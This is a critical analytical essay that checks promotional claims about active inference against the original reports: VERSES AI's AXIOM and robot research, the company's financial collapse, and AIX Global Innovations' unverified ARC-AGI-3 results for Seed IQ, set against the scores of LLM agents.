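Much of AXIOM's advantage comes from assumptions that the researchers built into it. They designed both the agent and the games, which consist of single-coloured shapes that move along continuous paths and seldom interact. AXIOM's assumptions fit just this kind of world. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered these assumptions, and they leave "more complex domains like Atari or Minecraft" to future work. Yet VERSES AI's press release *VERSES® Digital Brain Beats Google's Top AI At "Gameworld 10k" Atari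 Challenge* (2025) calls the ten games an "advanced successor" to the Atari challenge. It also advertises third-party validation by a consulting firm, Soothsayer Analytics, which reviewed the paper, proofs and code that VERSES AI submitted. That review is a useful check on the calculations but not on the choice of games.

The last column of the table complicates Holt's use of AXIOM to showcase active inference. Seeking information is one of the theory's distinctive features, but AXIOM scored higher without it on eight of the ten games. Heins and colleagues explain that early collisions are informative, so a curious agent repeats them and loses points. On Cross, the version without curiosity scored higher because it stopped crossing the road after a few accidents, not because it played skilfully. Heins and colleagues expect curiosity to matter more in games where rewards are hard to find.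 For now, the results support object-based Bayesian models more clearly than active inference's way of choosing actions.

### A robot in a simulated flat

Holt turned to robots in the summer of 2025 with *VERSES AI Changes Robotics Forever With Active Inference Breakthrough*, an article on a VERSES AI paper from July. The article describes a robot that can enter a place it has never seen, understand the task and carry it out. Holt writes that Friston led the research team, but he is not among the paper's five authors.

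Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks*, tested their controller on a simulated robot with wheels and one arm. The robot had to tidy a house, put away groceries and set a table. The controller's overall completion rate was 66.5%, compared with 54.7% for the best earlier system, from 2022, which used reinforcement learning to train separate skills and a planner to chain them together. The new controller completed 72.5% of the tidying tasks against the earlier system's 71%, 77% of the grocery tasks against 64%, and 50% of the table-setting tasks against 29%.

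The controller coordinates the robot's body well. If the arm cannot reach its target, the remaining error also drives the wheels, so the robot moves closer while it reaches. When a grasp fails, a higher level of the model tries another direction. Holt explains both behaviors well, reports the success rates correctly, and mentions that the researchers tuned the skills by hand.

That tuning, however, weakens her description of a robot that improvises. Each skill is a fixed sequence of goals that a person wrote, such as unfolding the arm, moving above the object and closing the gripper. The alternative grasping directions come from a set within the model. The robot plans its routes with A*, a standard path-finding algorithm from 1968, on a floor map that the researchers supplied, and it is told whether drawers and fridges are open. Grasping is also simplified, since any object within 15 centimetres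 of the gripper snaps into it. Holt adds that the work builds on AXIOM, but Pezzato and colleagues do not use it. They take only their 3D mapping method from the two VERSES AI projects that she names. Their simulation result is promising, but her headline would need support from a test on a physical robot in an unmapped room.

### Less data and less energy

Of Holt's two claims, the one about data has better support. The reinforcement learning robot trained for 100 million steps on each of seven skills, while Pezzato and colleagues tuned theirs over a handful of episodes. But engineers gave this second robot knowledge that the first had to learn, and nobody counted the hours this took. The saving in data may also shrink on problems whose structure engineers can't describe in advance. LLMs do most of their learning from unlabelled text, although Holt says in *Active Inference AI* that deep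 learning models, LLMs in particular, need massive labelled datasets. The large quantity of text gives LLMs a breadth of knowledge that neither AXIOM nor the active inference robot has.

Holt argues from the free energy principle that active inference is "inherently energy-efficient". This confuses two meanings of energy. Variational free energy is measured in nats, not joules. The agent at the window can lower its free energy by revising its belief about rain, however much electricity that revision uses.

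Holt also argues, more practically, that small agents can run near their sensors without a data centre, as with Genius on a laptop. The evidence from AXIOM is less clear, because VERSES AI advertised a 39-fold advantage over DreamerV3 in processor time in its press release, but the paper's figures imply a fivefold one. For the same 10,000 steps on an A100, a data-centre processor, AXIOM took about 30 minutes and DreamerV3 took 2.5 hours. The 39-fold figure seems to count only the steps each system needed to learn, 3,175 for AXIOM and 24,207 for DreamerV3. At the paper's speeds, these would take about 10 minutes and 6 hours, close to the times in the press release.

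BBF, the other opponent, took the same 30 minutes as AXIOM. Most of AXIOM's time goes to planning, which takes 252 to 534 milliseconds per step, compared with 18 for updating the model. Planning time grows in proportion to the number of plans it considers. None of the three contests measured electricity use. Small models probably use less electricity on small problems, but the same is true of a conventional Mastermind solver.

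### The forecast of October 2024

In *Active Inference AI*, published on 28 October 2024, Holt forecast that active inference was "set to displace LLMs" and other generative deep learning within a year. She expected it to beat them on efficiency, reliability and sustainability. Her examples included two VERSES AI projects, one to optimise taxi fleets in Abu Dhabi and one with Volvo to detect hidden obstacles.

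The article ends by inviting readers to explore Holt's new online courses and executive programme in active inference and the Spatial Web. According to AIX Global Innovations, the curriculum covers AXIOM and other VERSES AI methods. She therefore had a commercial interest in persuading companies that active inference was about to take over. This is a reason to check her claims against the original reports, but it is not evidence that VERSES AI paid her.

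The displacement did not happen within the year. In September 2025, Holt and Yam (2025) still described an industry that "fixates on LLMs and Agentic AI" while forward-thinking companies quietly prepared for active inference. A year later, OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Displacement is a matter of what people use, so the forecast was wrong, even though LLMs still make confident errors and their popularity doesn't prove they are reliable.

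VERSES AI's revenue was $155,000 in the year to March 2025, which includes the date of Holt's forecast, so the projects in Abu Dhabi and with Volvo can't have brought in much money that year. Revenue fell 92% after the company lost a major software contract, and its net loss was $43.0 million, according to Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. Genius went on sale in April 2025. Over the nine months to December, revenue rose to $818,632 against a net loss of $24.98 million, and Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Q3 2026 earnings summary* puts the company's cash at the end of the period at $67,954.

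René and his co-founder Dan Mapes resigned in February 2026, for what VERSES AI (2026) called personal reasons. On 18 June VERSES AI announced that it would discontinue its AI operations, and Cboe Canada suspended trading in its shares the next day, as Stockwatch's *Verses AI suspended by Cboe* (2026) reported. This was eighteen months after Holt had announced the company's victory over OpenAI. VERSES AI attributed the decision to "the state of our product development" and the time needed to reach revenue, as well as its lack of capital. It had also faced a $9.9 million arbitration award, so its failure may have been partly unrelated to its science.

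## Holt's own company and the ARC-AGI-3 claim, 2026

By the time VERSES AI gave up its AI operations, Holt was selling her own system, Seed IQ. She is chief executive of AIX Global Innovations, which she founded with Denis Ovseyenko, a software architect whom the company also calls Denis O. The company's *Founders* page credits him with Seed IQ's technical foundation, which he laid after decades of building systems for banks, technology firms and governments. Holt handles strategy, partnerships and market positioning. Her newsletter's title now includes the product's name, according to Sidestack's directory entry *AIX Global Innovations & Seed IQ*.

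AIX describes Seed IQ as a control layer, meaning software that sits above a customer's existing systems and coordinates them as conditions change. Its first intended markets are quantum computing, energy use in data centres, and automated warehouses. The company cites Seed IQ's performance on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks for AI, as evidence that the system works.

### What AIX discloses about the method

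AIX Global Innovations describes Seed IQ as "Built on Active Inference, physics-based dynamics, and decentralized multi-agent control" on its product page, *Seed IQ™ (Intelligence + Quantum)*. In *ARC AGI 3 General Intelligence Benchmark*, the company says that Seed IQ represents a problem as a "continuous belief field" and lets the field settle into a solution.

One of AIX's examples is a grid of walls and empty cells, where the solver has to fill the empty cells that walls enclose. Seed IQ gives each empty cell a probability of being outside. The walls stay fixed while these probabilities adjust to reduce inconsistency. The probability stays high for cells with a path to the edge of the grid and falls for enclosed cells. In AIX's example, the probabilities settled in 11 steps.

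A procedure like this can work. Suppose the empty cells on the edge start at 1, all other empty cells start at 0, and each empty cell repeatedly copies the highest value next to it. The 1s spread inwards and stop at the walls. This is a version of flood fill, a standard algorithm that paint programs use. AIX says Seed IQ does not run flood fill but agrees that Seed IQ reaches the same answer as classical algorithms.

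The harder part of such a puzzle is discovering from a few examples that enclosure is what matters. A field whose cells hold "the probability of being outside" already contains that idea. AIX's other example has the same problem. It turns a 2×2 grid into a 6×6 one by repeating it with alternating rows, and Seed IQ enforces agreement within rows and alternation between them, which is the rule the solver is supposed to find. AIX says it uses no hand-coded rules but does not explain how the system arrives at these constraints.

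Both examples come from AIX's work on the two older benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. AIX says it tested Seed IQ on them with its own simulator, which generates new puzzles in the benchmarks' format. AIX gives no overall score and elsewhere calls these tests "preliminary evaluations". Whoever writes a puzzle generator decides which kinds of puzzle it can produce, so success on those puzzles does not show how many of the benchmarks' hidden puzzles Seed IQ would solve.

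It is also unclear whether Seed IQ is active inference in Friston's sense, which requires a generative model, beliefs that minimise variational free energy, and actions chosen for their low expected free energy. AIX Global Innovations says that the wall puzzle "minimizes free energy", but gives neither the generative model nor the expression for free energy. The puzzle involves no actions, so at most it illustrates the theory's account of perception. Many other methods also find an answer by minimising some energy over a grid. For groups of agents, AIX refers to "shared belief propagation", which resembles the white paper's pooling of beliefs, but doesn't specify what the agents exchange or how they avoid counting the same observation twice.

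Neither the product page nor the benchmark account cites a paper or published code, so outsiders have to trust that Seed IQ uses active inference. This matters a great deal for Holt's wider argument, though customers may not care, because strong results from Seed IQ would be evidence for active inference only if active inference produced them.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation co-founded by the AI researchers François Chollet and Mike Knoop, launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a set of small video games that come without instructions or a stated goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning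 and plan how to achieve it.

The score depends on how few actions the player needs. For each level, the human baseline is the number of actions taken by a middle-ranked person among the testers who completed it on their first attempt. The level score is

(human actions / agent actions)²

with the ratio capped at 1.15. An agent that needs 20 actions where the human needed 10 therefore scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Thinking, running code and other internal steps do not count as actions. Later levels have more weight, because early ones serve as tutorials and can sometimes be won by luck. For example, random play wins the first level of the game LS20 about once in 355 attempts. In a game with five levels, the first contributes a fifteenth of the score and the last a third.

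The foundation published 25 of the 135 games for demonstration and kept the other 110 hidden, half for testing commercial models and half for its prize competition.

### Seed IQ on the three public games

Before the launch, only three games were public. AIX says it first opened the developer toolkit on 13 March 2026 and that two days later Seed IQ had solved all three games, completing all 20 levels in 536 actions. This put it fourth on an unverified leaderboard, behind three people tied at 528.

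AIX says LS20 became harder on 21 March without any announcement. Some objects began to move, others pushed the player, and waste in early levels now made later ones harder. Seed IQ solved all 20 levels again, this time in 681 actions.

| Game | Seed IQ's actions | Human baseline | Seed IQ's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LS20, after the change | 433 | 546 | 86.46% |
| VC33 | 173 | 307 | 100% |
| FT09 | 75 | 163 | 100% |

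The average is 95.49%. Seed IQ finished LS20 with 113 fewer actions than the human baseline but still lost points. The benchmark scores each level separately, so Seed IQ must have used more actions than the baseline on at least one level.

These are good scores, but AIX does not report how many times Seed IQ had played each game before these runs, or whether its developers adjusted the system between runs. This affects the comparison with people because the human baselines come from people seeing a game for the first time, and their totals include the actions they spent finding out how it works. A player who already knows the rules needs fewer actions. The claim that Seed IQ adapted to the new LS20 "on the fly" is uncertain for the same reason.

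### Why public games cannot settle it

Anyone can study a public game before building an agent to play it. To show how far this can go, the ARC Prize Foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. We therefore cannot tell from a record of successful moves whether the player worked them out during the game. The program is not evidence about how Seed IQ played.

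A subtler problem arises when developers build a real problem-solving agent with particular games in mind. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses (programs that manage an LLM's memory and tools) for LS20, FT09 and VC33, the three games Seed IQ played. It then tested the harnesses on public games their builders had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one game and 0.0% on another.

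More public games would not solve this. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported about 99% on the whole public set with Claude models (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). The best verified score on hidden games at the time was 7.78%. In August, Bedi reported a perfect score on all 25 public games with an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, 2026). If success on public games proved general intelligence, these LLM agents would have at least as strong a claim to it as Seed IQ.

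Hidden games test whether an agent can cope with something its builders did not prepare it for, even if the games are no harder than the public ones. The technical report describes the hidden games as harder, but ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now describes the set used for commercial models as easier.

AIX would have difficulty getting a verified score while keeping Seed IQ closed. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize tests commercial models from companies with more than $10 million in monthly revenue from them. Anyone else who wants verification has to publish the full solution, but AIX says it wants to sell applications while "protecting the core Seed IQ™ architecture".

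The prize competition also uses hidden games, but the foundation's texts are unclear about whether entrants can keep their code private. Under the technical report, participants must publish their solutions "in order to receive prize money", so a company could perhaps enter, decline the money and keep its code private. But ARC Prize also tells entrants that competing officially and benefiting from its private evaluations "comes with a commitment to transparency and openness", which supports a company's belief that it would have to publish.

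AIX could get useful evidence without resolving that question. Someone outside the company could design ten new games in the same format, and AIX could let Seed IQ play them once in front of observers. Neither side would have to share its code. Seed IQ has no entry in ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of model scores up to 20 November 2026.

### Was it a failure of deep learning?

AIX drew a much larger conclusion from the launch. It noted that other agents had scored between 2% and 8% before LS20 changed, but that none scored above 0.50% in the days after the launch. It called this drop "a structural failure in agent performance" and blamed deep learning's dependence on previously seen patterns.

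Its main example is StochasticGoose, an agent that uses a neural network to predict which actions will change the screen. AIX says the agent's score fell from 12.58% to 0.25% because LS20 became more complex. But the 12.58% came from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* in the summer of 2025, which scored agents on three private games. The official leaderboard launched in March uses a different and much larger hidden set, so the two scores come from different games and the drop can't show the effect of changing LS20.

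AIX also compared Seed IQ's score on public games with other systems' scores on hidden ones. LLMs had also done well on the three games that Seed IQ played. According to the technical report, the Duke harness solved all three in pre-launch testing, with about as many actions as people need, and so did a harness from Symbolica AI.

The hidden-set scores were still very low in March, and AIX had good reason to find that striking. But if the cause had been structural, better models of the same kind should have stayed near zero. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% at launch, GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% later that month. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another.

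The 62.7% comes from the standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it saves and loses the rest of its reasoning. The 99.9% comes from the provider adapter, which uses the model company's own way of managing memory. It preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations to fit the context window. An agent that has spent 40 moves working out what a moving block does can then build on that work without reconstructing it from notes.

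OpenAI had argued for these features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It cited a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, while GPT-5.6 solved all six levels with the two settings on. OpenAI benefits from a setup that favours its models, but ARC Prize's own tests have since confirmed that the settings make a large difference.

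ARC Prize announced its results for the year on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives standard scores for three models, which the table shows beside the September result. The second figure for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not label the setup, but the figure is too high to be the standard score.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
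| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Tufa Labs, which built StochasticGoose, won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56% on hidden games. Its entry at the competition's halfway stage in June used a small open LLM that played by writing and running Python (ARC Prize, 2026). LLMs also did well on the older benchmarks, with GPT-6.2 scoring 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

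These results refute the claim that deep learning cannot handle unfamiliar, changing environments of this kind. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that the model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of what was happening. An LLM was building models of games it had never seen as it played them, which Holt and AIX had said only a different kind of system would do.

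The results only partly refute AIX's point about prior data. An LLM needs an enormous amount of training before it can learn a new game in a few dozen moves, and some of that training may have resembled the test. In the technical report, the foundation says it believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. It cites Google's Gemini 3, which used those benchmarks' colour code in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. Keeping the games hidden prevents a model from memorising the answers, but it can't rule out practice on similar games.

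Cost is the other weak point. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or roughly $20 a game. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra cost $48,090 at medium effort and scored 38.6%, while at maximum effort it needed fewer moves and cost only $26,098. A system that played hidden games equally well for a few dollars would be an advance. Seed IQ could be such a system, but AIX's account of its ARC-AGI-3 runs doesn't include the running cost.
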